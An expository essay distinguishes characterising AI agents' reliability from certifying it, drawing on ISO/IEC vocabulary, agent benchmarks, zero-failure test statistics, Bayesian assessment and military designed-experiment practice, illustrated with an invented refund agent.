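# Characterising and certifying the reliability of AI systems

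## What it means to characterise a system and to certify one

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does its intended job without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. Characterising a system means measuring how it performs across a range of conditions and reporting all the results without a verdict. Certifying it means formally stating, on the authority of a responsible body (usually a third party), that it meets specified requirements within a stated scope. This distinction goes back to weapons testing. It matters for AI because developers now give work to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that act through software tools. Some of that work, such as paying refunds or changing bookings, takes effect before anyone checks it.

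Characterising and certifying a system draw on much of the same evidence, and people easily confuse them. For example, customers may read a developer's good published test scores as approval, or a buyer may take a certificate that covers one narrow use as a measurement of general quality.

### Reliability as engineers define it

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone needed a definition for AI. In Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the *reliability* entry describes an ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". A companion entry, *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, defines it as a probability, R(t₁, t₂), of performing as required between times t₁ and t₂ under given conditions. This usually assumes that the item works at t₁. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles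 or distance travelled, so requests are a sensible unit for an agent that handles them.

AI test results usually give a success rate per task but not the interval over which the system must work without failure. An agent that succeeds on 99% of single requests has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of completing a hundred requests without a failure, if its failures are independent. The chance is different if failures cluster, as they would when a payment system goes down for an hour.

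To assign a value to R, we must first specify what counts as a failure, which demands the system will face, and what range of conditions applies.

A failure is a departure from correct service, so someone has to define correct service in advance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that for AI the definition must cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong outcomes. By their definition, an agent fails if it completes its task through an unauthorised action or by exposing private data. They also count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. The answer key can also be wrong. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents issue refunds and change bookings, originally had 50 airline tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only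 26 of them because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set because errors in the test no longer lowered the agents' scores.

The demand distribution is the mix of tasks and inputs that a system meets in use. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. The same agent will fail more often in a shop whose customers write long, muddled messages than in one whose customers fill in a form. The operating envelope is the set of conditions to which a reliability claim applies, including which users, languages and tools it covers and whether those tools are working. The demand distribution weights the conditions within the envelope by how often they occur.

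Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. They include the distribution of inputs in the envelope, but it helps to keep the two separate, because a certifier can change the envelope while customers go on asking for the same things. They apply this rule to self-driving cars. The envelope is California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019, for the test vehicles of four companies. A failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and the evidence is the companies' mandatory reports together with the miles driven. They point out a known weakness in this definition of failure, which is that it misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over from the car.

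Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence stays valid only while the stated conditions remain materially unchanged. If a developer changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

Much AI research uses the word "reliability" more loosely. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition across industries, and defines it for AI by how consistently a model performs over time and under varying conditions. But an agent can be perfectly consistent without being reliable at all. One measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, outcome consistency, takes the share p of repeated runs in which an agent solves a task and computes (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, but also if it always fails, even though an agent that always fails has a reliability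 of zero by the IEC's definition. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure consistency separately from capability, but readers need to check which sense of "reliability" an AI paper uses.

### Measuring without a verdict

Their study is a good example of characterisation. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks and repeated each task five times. They also varied the conditions by rewording each instruction in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing the formats in which the tools exchange data. They then computed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The output is a reliability profile, a set of measured results by condition or by aspect of reliability, and it includes information that would be lost in a single score. For instance, most models coped well with broken tools,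 but rewording the instructions hurt some models far more than others.

No model passed or failed, because nobody had set a pass mark. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into production, but they don't name the levels. They probably couldn't, because the right levels depend on what a wrong refund costs and whether a person checks it first, and the measurements don't cover either. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

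### A statement that someone answers for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain a common vocabulary for conformity assessment, the work of demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. In *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), attestation is the "issue of a statement", based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Certification is "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", except for accreditation, which is the attestation that a testing or certifying body is competent. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A statement issued by the provider is a declaration, even if the provider hires a consultant who works under its control.

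Several activities lead up to the statement:

- Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure.
- An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far the object fulfils requirements that someone defined beforehand.
- Verification confirms that a claim is true, for example a claim about results already obtained ("the agent resolved 98% of last month's test requests").
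- Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, which may lie in the future ("the agent is fit to handle next year's refunds").

A review of the findings comes next, then a decision, and only then the attestation. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, assigns a separate standard to each activity: ISO/IEC 17025 to testing, ISO/IEC 17029 to verification and validation, and ISO/IEC 17065 to the certification of products, processes and services. Characterisation is closest to testing, which a laboratory can do without attesting to anything.

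Under the standard, an attestation applies only within its scope, and the assurance it conveys is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Keeping the statement valid requires continued assessment, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts certification with measurement more bluntly. It describes certification as a determination by an independent body, typically a regulator, that involves "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment". "Legal" is a little strong, since a great deal of certification applies voluntary standards. Regulators are also not always third parties. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the organisations that represent users, so strictly their approvals would be second-party attestation,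 for which the standard has no name. People call these approvals certification anyway, so a general definition can only say that the certifier is "usually a third party". But the paper is right to separate certification from measurement. A scientist can establish that an agent succeeds on 93% of reworded requests, but whether that is enough depends on what the rule requires.

| | Characterisation | Certification |
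|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does performance vary with the conditions? | Does this system meet these requirements within this scope? |
| Timing of the requirement | None needed; a user may bring one later | Fixed before the assessment begins |
| Evidence sought | Measurements spread over many conditions, especially where performance starts to drop | Evidence on each requirement, enough to support a decision |
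| Form of the result | A reliability profile: figures by condition, with their uncertainty | A statement of conformity with a stated scope |
| Who answers for it | The people who measured, for the accuracy of the figures | The issuing body, for the decision |
| How long it holds | As a record of the tested version, indefinitely; as a guide to the current system, until the system or its conditions change | Until it expires or the issuer suspends or withdraws it |
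| Costliest error | Missing a condition in which the system does badly | Passing a system that does not meet the requirement |

The last row affects how people test. Someone characterising a system should put effort into unusual cases, because the profile is meant to reveal unexplored weaknesses. A certifier has to worry about borderline systems, which could pass through a lucky run of tests. Wrongly refusing a certificate also does harm, but the developer will notice and complain. The people who rely on a wrongly certified system usually can't tell until something goes wrong.

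### One refund agent, three rules

In an invented example, a shop's AI refund agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary requests, 93% of the same requests in unusual phrasing, and 80% of requests during which a software tool fails. Ordinary requests make up 80% of the shop's demand, reworded ones 15%, and those with a tool failure 5%. The example assumes that these percentages are known exactly, though a real test could only estimate them.

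| Condition | Success rate | Requests per 10,000 | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 8,000 | 160 |
| Reworded | 93% | 1,500 | 105 |
| Tool failure | 80% | 500 | 100 |
| All requests | 96.35% | 10,000 | 365 |

The average is 0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 93% + 0.05 × 80% = 96.35%.

Whether the agent passes certification depends on the certifier's rule and scope, even though the agent and its characterisation stay the same. The agent passes if the rule is "90% on average", but fails if it is "90% in every condition", because it reaches only 80% when tools fail. If the certifier keeps the second rule but excludes tool failures from the scope, the agent passes again, with 98% and 93% in the remaining conditions.

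The shop can use the average to estimate roughly how many complaints to expect, but if ordinary and reworded requests stay in their present proportion, the average won't fall below 90% until tool failures reach about 42% of all requests. Requiring 90% in every condition protects customers who write in during an outage. Excluding tool failures is reasonable if the shop switches the agent off whenever a tool breaks. If the shop leaves it running, 100 of the 365 failures, more than a quarter, fall on requests outside the certificate's scope, which few customers will read.

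The form of the profile also affects whether a certifier can use it. Rabanser and colleagues report robustness as a ratio, the success rate under a disturbance divided by the success rate without it. The refund agent would score 0.95 for rewording and 0.82 for tool failures. An agent whose success rate dropped from 50% to 41% would also score 0.82. The ratio works for comparing how much systems degrade, but a certifier with a 90% rule needs the underlying rates.

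Changing the definition of failure would change the characterisation itself. Say that in 60 of the 100 failures during tool outages, the agent recognised the problem, paid nothing and passed the customer to a member of staff. If the shop counts such a handover as correct service, in line with the view of Pan and colleagues, the success rate in that condition rises from 80% to 92%, and the agent passes "90% in every condition" with nothing excluded. Either definition may be defensible, but a developer who picks one after seeing the results is in effect choosing whether the agent passes, and so has to define failure before the test.

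### Characterised, then certified: reference materials

Metrology, the science of measurement, has kept the two steps apart for decades. A reference material is a substance, such as soil or a metal alloy, that laboratories use to calibrate instruments and check their methods. ISO's *Reference materials* (2015), a vocabulary, defines characterisation as the determination of such a material's property values or attributes during production. (ISO (2026) has since revised the definitions of a certified reference material and a certified value.)

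ISO's *Reference materials* (2024) gives guidance on producing a reference material. For a soil with a known lead content, the steps would be roughly these. The producer specifies the material, its intended use and, if the material will be certified, the target uncertainty. It obtains and prepares the soil, then checks that the lead content is the same in every jar and does not drift in storage. It characterises the soil by measuring the lead, and combines the uncertainties from all these studies. Then it writes the certificate and keeps monitoring the soil afterwards.

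The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells materials of this kind, and the accompanying document can list certified and non-certified values in separate sections. NIST's *SRM Definitions* describes a certified value as one for which NIST has the highest confidence in its accuracy and has investigated or accounted for every known or suspected source of bias. A non-certified value is a best estimate that does not meet NIST's criteria for certification. Both values come from measurement, and may even come from material in the same jar. Certification adds a standard that the evidence must meet and an institution that vouches that the evidence meets it.

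ISO's standards require every such certificate to state a period of validity (NIST, 2025). Under NIST's *SRM Terms and Conditions*, all values, certified or not, become void if the user stores the material improperly, contaminates it or modifies it. The rule about retesting an AI system after a change follows the same logic, but developers modify their systems far more often than chemists modify reference materials.

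The parallel fails in one respect. A certificate for soil with 40 milligrams of lead per kilogram requires the producer to know that value well enough, but sets no limit on the lead. An AI certificate like the one in the refund example requires a certain level of performance. A third party could instead follow the metrologist's approach and certify that the refund agent's three success rates are accurate to within stated margins, leaving each buyer to apply their own rule. ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows this, since a claim can be the object of an assessment.

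### "Certificates" in machine-learning papers

In machine-learning research, "certificate" often refers instead to a mathematical guarantee, meaning a bound or proof about a system's behaviour under stated assumptions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), for example, describes a method that samples an agent's answers and derives a statistical guarantee. The guarantee is condensed into a "reliability level", the highest confidence level at which the agent's most frequent answer is trustworthy. The paper explicitly replaces the usual test of whether a system reaches a fixed level with a measurement of which level it qualifies for. Despite the title, the result is a characterisation, because no requirement is set in advance and no body decides whether the system has met one. Reliability engineers have adopted this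 use of the word too. Pan and colleagues write that bounds which allow for dependence between agents give "a more defensible certificate" than multiplying the reliabilities of the parts.

A bound of this sort can be strong evidence for a certifier. A guarantee of at least 95% success would support a finding that a system meets a 90% requirement, provided the certifier has checked by other means that the assumptions behind the mathematics hold where the system will be used. A company that calls its model "certified" because of such a bound may be following the custom of its field, but no independent body has decided anything about the model. It is clearer to call the bound a mathematical guarantee and to keep "certificate" for the document that a certifier issues.

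## Statistical theory: what a number of tests can support

Suppose a certifier requires a refund agent to handle at least 99% of requests correctly, and the agent completes a test without failure. Whether that result is good enough depends on the number of trials. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of passing all ten trials in a ten-trial test, so ten passes are very weak evidence that an agent meets the 99% requirement.

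### The zero-failure bound

If an agent succeeds on each trial with probability r, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is rⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence in a reliability of at least r chooses n so that rⁿ is no more than 0.05. An agent exactly at r then has at most a 5% chance of a clean run, and any worse agent has a smaller one. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

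n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r

For r = 0.99 this comes to 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For r = 0.999 the answer is 2,995. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a quick approximation is 3 divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993), in *Planning and Certifying Software*, give the numbers for several levels of confidence:

| Reliability claimed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
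|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.9% little more than doubles the length of a test, whereas raising the required reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times longer. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the same arithmetic. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's table, in which the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence ranges from 300 for the lowest of four safety levels to 300,000 for the highest.

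The 95% confidence level describes the method, because any particular claim is either right or wrong, as Poore and colleagues point out. A tester who applies the rule for years can expect to pass at most one in twenty of the inadequate systems submitted. The share of passes that are mistakes also depends on which systems people submit. For example, if every system falls slightly short of 99% reliability, every pass is a mistake.

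### Passing bad systems and failing good ones

The 299-trial rule protects the buyer from accepting an unreliable agent, but it often rejects a maker's agent that meets the requirement. An agent whose true reliability is 99.5% fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet its chance of passing is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 requests.

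Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The zero-failure rule controls only the consumer's risk. A tester can bring down the producer's risk as well by running a longer test and allowing a few failures. Both rules in this table give a borderline agent, at exactly 99%, about a 5% chance of passing:

| True success rate | Chance of passing: 299 trials, no failures | Chance of passing: 628 trials, up to two failures |
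|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 97% |

Poore and colleagues work through the same trade-off at 90% confidence. If the requirement is no more than one failure in 100 uses, a system that fails once in 500 has more than a one-in-three chance of failing a 230-trial test that allows no failures. Running 531 trials and allowing two failures reduces that chance to less than 10%. They also note that a certifier who allows failures may approve software with known faults. If the developer fixes those faults, the certificate lapses, because the test was of the unfixed version.

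### Three hundred trials, spent two ways

A tester with a budget of 300 trials can draw all of them at random from the demand distribution. If the agent never fails, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a reliability of at least 0.05^(1/300), or 99%, for that mix of requests. The tester can also choose twelve conditions, such as reworded requests or a broken tool, and run 25 trials in each. This shows how performance varies between conditions, but 25 trials without a failure support only 0.05^(1/25), about 89%, in that condition. If the tester wants all twelve bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, and splits the 5% allowance evenly among them, each bound drops to about 80%.

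The random sample is bad at finding rare faults. Suppose the agent handles every request correctly except those from customers who paid by gift card, which make up 0.5% of demand and which it always gets wrong. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of including none of these, in which case the agent passes. The 99% claim is still true, since the agent is 99.5% reliable on this mix, but every gift-card customer gets the wrong refund. If gift cards are one of the tester's twelve conditions, the first trial of that condition reveals the fault.

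Spreading the trials evenly across the twelve conditions has the opposite weakness, because only 25 trials test the most common condition. Suppose ordinary requests make up 80% of demand and the agent fails on 8% of them. There is about a 12% chance that all 25 ordinary trials succeed, whereas a random sample would contain about 240 ordinary requests and almost certainly include a failure. If all 300 evenly spread trials succeed, they support a success rate of only about 91% for the overall mix. They would support 99% if the twelve conditions were equally common.

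One data set can serve both purposes if the tester plans for it. This is simplest when the requirement applies to each condition separately, because a profile with enough trials per condition is then also the evidence for the decision. At 299 trials per condition, twelve conditions require 3,588 trials. If the requirement applies to the average, the tester needs to know each condition's share of demand and should give the common conditions more trials. A random sample can also yield a rough profile if the tester records which condition each trial falls under. In the shop from the earlier example, though, only about 15 of 300 requests would involve a tool failure, and 15 trials that all succeed support a reliability of only about 82% in that condition.

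The tester also has to fix the plan in advance. Someone looking for weaknesses tends to follow up a failure with similar cases, so the overall success rate depends on where they looked.

### Where testing runs out

These numbers are manageable for an agent that has to be right 99% or 99.9% of the time. Some software has to be far more reliable, and two papers in the early 1990s argued that testing could not show that it was. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement close to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The system may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. Stopping at one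 failure also leaves large error risks. Reducing both risks to a few percent requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli considered is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that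 cause frequent failures turn up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused failures.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, and the program runs once a second, the chance that two fail together is only about one in a hundred million per hour. But versions written by different programmers tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million test cases, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli show that a century of testing might reveal no coincident failure even though the system fails some 300 times more often than the independence calculation implies. There is even less reason to assume independence for agents that share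 a language model than for programs written by separate teams.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. A refund agent partly qualifies, since a tester can simulate thousands of requests in parallel. It also doesn't have to meet a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

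Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a clean record says about the future. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). An observer's prior beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further t is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

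For an observer who starts with no view about λ (a = 1, b = 0), this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. The same holds for separate trials if every success rate was equally credible beforehand. An agent with 299 clean trials then has a 300/599 chance, almost exactly 50%, of another 299.

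An assessor who wants to claim far more than the test can show must therefore have believed most of the claim beforehand. In one example, an assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

Daniels and Tudor think this was too pessimistic. They point out that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, no airliner was lost because software developed to the industry's standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. That record is impressive, but it accumulated after certification, and Littlewood and Strigini had said that showing such reliability would take a great deal of operational use. The record also leaves out accidents in which software correctly followed unsafe requirements, as Daniels and Tudor say happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

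In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what an assessor can claim, which depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers can be trusted.

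### Certification by usage testing

Poore and colleagues, writing about ordinary software, consider its statistical certification practical. They define a use as whatever unit suits the service, such as a transaction or a completed phone call, and reliability as the probability that the software correctly handles a use picked at random from the "use distribution", their name for the demand distribution. They argue that if testers generate their cases from this distribution, the only remaining sources of error are sampling error, which the confidence level controls, and mistakes in the distribution itself.

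Poore and colleagues also tried to draw stronger conclusions from fewer tests, using a model that assumes the mean time to failure grows by a constant factor from one version to the next. On a project of about 24,000 lines of code, testers ran 989 cases and saw 36 failures, fixing faults as they went. The model predicted a reliability of 99.78% for the final version. That version had run only 100 cases, all without failure, which supports about 97% under the zero-failure bound, so the rest of the claim depends on the growth curve. They acknowledge that the estimates will be poor if the software doesn't improve at the assumed rate, and that supporting such a figure at a set level of confidence might take more tests.

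### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result that any of those priors gives (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

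Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that an agent's failure rate is 0.1% or lower, and wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1%. The worst prior puts the probability θ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%, where an inadequate agent is most likely to get through the test. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence is at least

θ × 0.999ⁿ / (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

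With θ at 90%, 83 clean trials are enough. With θ at 80% it takes 173, and with θ at 50% it takes 326, which is more than the 299 of the zero-failure test. (The two kinds of confidence differ, since this one is a degree of belief about the agent in question.)

Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the assessor needs some basis for θ, such as a track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its attempts, an observer who started with no view should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good releases in a row, that is 90%. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between software products. Similarity seems no easier to measure for language models.

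Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, model and set of observations, so a prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be for another. The assumption that trials are independent also matters a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, if the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can reduce an assessor's confidence. This can happen because, if successes tend to come in long streaks, a clean run may mean only that the test took place during a streak.

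Failure records that lack detail can also mislead an assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A refund agent's failure log has the same gap if it doesn't separate overpayments from refusals.

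### Why the sums go wrong for AI

Daniels and Tudor object to treating software runs as independent trials, because programs carry information over from one run to the next. A program with a faulty counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles leap days could run without failure from March 2016 until 29 February 2020. They accept that the assumption may hold for simple software that keeps no memory between runs. An agent that starts each request afresh is closer to this than one that keeps notes on its customers, but both depend on databases and payment systems that change over time.

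Repeated runs of one task are a more common problem in AI testing. Suppose a tester runs the 26 airline tasks that remain in the corrected τ-bench five times each and sees no failures. If the 130 runs were independent, they would support a reliability of 97.7%. But if the agent either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information about other tasks, and 26 clean trials support only 89%. Language models vary from run to run, so the right figure will usually lie between the two. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but a certifier with a fixed budget learns more from new tasks. Even the 89% figure holds only if the tasks are a random sample of what customers ask, and benchmark tasks are usually written for the benchmark.

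Before a service launches, its demand distribution is a guess, and after launch the distribution changes. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. In the gift-card example, if gift cards grow from 0.5% of requests to 5%, the agent's reliability falls from 99.5% to 95%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If 5% of next year's requests are of a kind the test never sampled, a 99% claim for the old mix guarantees only 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%, for the new one.

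When an agent is updated, the count of test trials starts again from zero. A developer who changes the agent every week and retests it fully would need 15,548 trials a year to maintain a claim of 99% reliability. Retesting also gives a poor agent more chances to pass by luck. If a developer submits twenty versions of an agent that never rises above 99%, and each takes a fresh 299-trial test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Some researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence across a change, but their methods rely on assumptions, such as that the new version is an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program.

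Graders, whether people, scripts or other language models, sometimes pass wrong answers and sometimes fail correct ones. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, 299 clean trials support a reliability of 98% instead of 99%. If it wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. The correct answer may also be hard to establish. Salako and Muhammad note that when a car's safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Their model doesn't account for errors in these judgments.

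Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, recommend listing such doubts and adjusting the statistical confidence to account for them. They regard the exact calculation as an open research question, but a rough one is easy. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the grading and the demand distribution are sound, and treats the test as no evidence if they aren't. A confidence of 95% then falls to about 86%, and more trials cannot raise it above 90%.

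## Designed experiments: measuring reliability across conditions

In a designed experiment, the tester varies the conditions according to a plan to find out which of them change the result. Statisticians developed the methods over decades of agricultural, industrial and military testing. When US weapons testers had to decide what their tests were for, they explicitly distinguished certifying a system from characterising it.

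### What a weapons test is for

Before the US armed forces put a new weapon into full production, they run an operational test on it under conditions meant to resemble real use. In the 1990s a National Research Council panel examined the plans for several of these tests. The panel's final report, *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), describes two purposes. The tests helped to certify, by significance testing, that a weapon met its written requirements, and they exposed serious deficiencies that designers had to correct before full production. The panel wanted testers to put more emphasis on finding deficiencies.

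The panel connected this recommendation with a complaint that evaluators usually averaged results over all the test environments and compared that single figure with the requirement. Its interim report, the National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*, shows how an average can hide differences between environments. A missile with an average hit rate of 60% may hit 60% of the time in every environment, or it may always hit in 60% of environments and never in the rest. Testers knew that a flaw might appear in only some scenarios, but their tests were usually too small to measure each scenario separately. For the Apache Longbow helicopter, the Army planned 30 mock battles, half of them with an older version for comparison, and had 46 measures of performance to assess.

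The two purposes also call for different trials. Suppose a vehicle has to carry 20 tons. By testing it at 25 tons, the Army learns a little less about its performance at 20 but finds out what happens when someone overloads it. This is useful because, in the panel's view, future demands are hard to predict. Operational testers usually kept to the most likely conditions, so they learned little about how weapons behave under strain. One possible reason, according to the interim report, is that readers might mistake poor results in an extreme scenario for typical ones.

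### Factors, levels and power

Fifteen years later, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), went further than the panel. *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memo from the director to the services' test agencies, defines the goal of operational testing as "to characterize a system's performance across the operational envelope". The memo objects to the then-common practice of sizing a test by working out how many trials would settle a single hypothesis about the overall average. That calculation ignores where in the envelope the trials fall, so it would rate a test with every trial in one corner as highly as one that covers the whole envelope.

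Training slides in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) use the example of a guided rocket that must land less than 2 metres from its target. The testers model how the miss distance depends on the conditions, rather than averaging all the misses, and look for conditions in which the rocket fails the requirement. DOT&E points out that if the model is precise enough, testers can also use it to tell whether the rocket meets the requirement in each condition.

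A condition that may affect the result is a factor, and the values that the tester gives it are its levels. Another training example compares a new air-to-ground missile with an old one. The other factors are range, altitude and airspeed, and each of the four has two levels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, with one shot for each. The new missile missed by about 17 on average and the old one by about 18, a difference well within chance. Range and speed mattered much more:

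| Average miss distance | Lower speed | Higher speed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11 | 9 |
| Long range | 10 | 41 |

Long range and high speed together make the missile miss badly, though neither does any harm alone. Statisticians call this an interaction. A tester who started at short range and low speed, and changed one factor at a time, would have seen misses of 9 and 10 instead of 11 and concluded that neither factor mattered. The design also uses shots efficiently, because all 16 count towards every comparison. Eight shots at long range are compared with eight at short range, and the 16 are split evenly in the same way for speed, altitude and missile type.

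Testers can get more precise estimates from a small sample by making assumptions about how the factors combine. The National Research Council panel gives an invented example of a missile test with one shot at each of four distances, with and without smoke. If the analyst assumes nothing, each of the eight estimates uses only one shot and has variance σ². If smoke adds the same amount to the miss at every distance, all eight shots help to estimate each condition and the variance falls to 0.625σ². If the miss also grows linearly with distance, the variance falls to 0.475σ² at the nearest and farthest distances and 0.275σ² at the middle ones, which is as precise as firing two to four shots in each condition. The refund agent test in the previous section gave weak bounds because each of its twelve conditions was estimated from its own 25 trials alone. Modelling could strengthen those estimates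 in the same way.

If the assumption is wrong, the estimates will be biased. In the air-to-ground example, an analyst who assumed that the effects of range and speed add together would predict an average miss of about 33 for long, fast shots, but the actual average was 41.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The training slides give the power of a planned 32-run test of a shipboard computer network. If a heavy load changed the response time by one standard deviation of its ordinary variation, the test had a 93% chance of detecting the change. The chance fell to 54% for a change half that size. Both figures are for a 20% risk of a false alarm. For the comparison of four security classification levels, with only eight runs each, the chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation effect was 60%.

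For the refund agent, a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 46 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 98% success to 80%. Detecting a drop from 98% to 93% takes about 270 per condition. Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Recording a quantity instead of a pass or a fail also reduces it. DOT&E recommends measuring how far a missile missed, or how long a sensor took to detect a chemical. A refund tester could record the size of each error in pounds.

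The slides also describe a submarine's sonar that seemed worse at finding mines than in an earlier test. When analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the recently upgraded part of the sonar. The sonar had seemed worse because the second minefield contained a different mix of mines. The refund agent's average fell for the same reason in the gift-card example.

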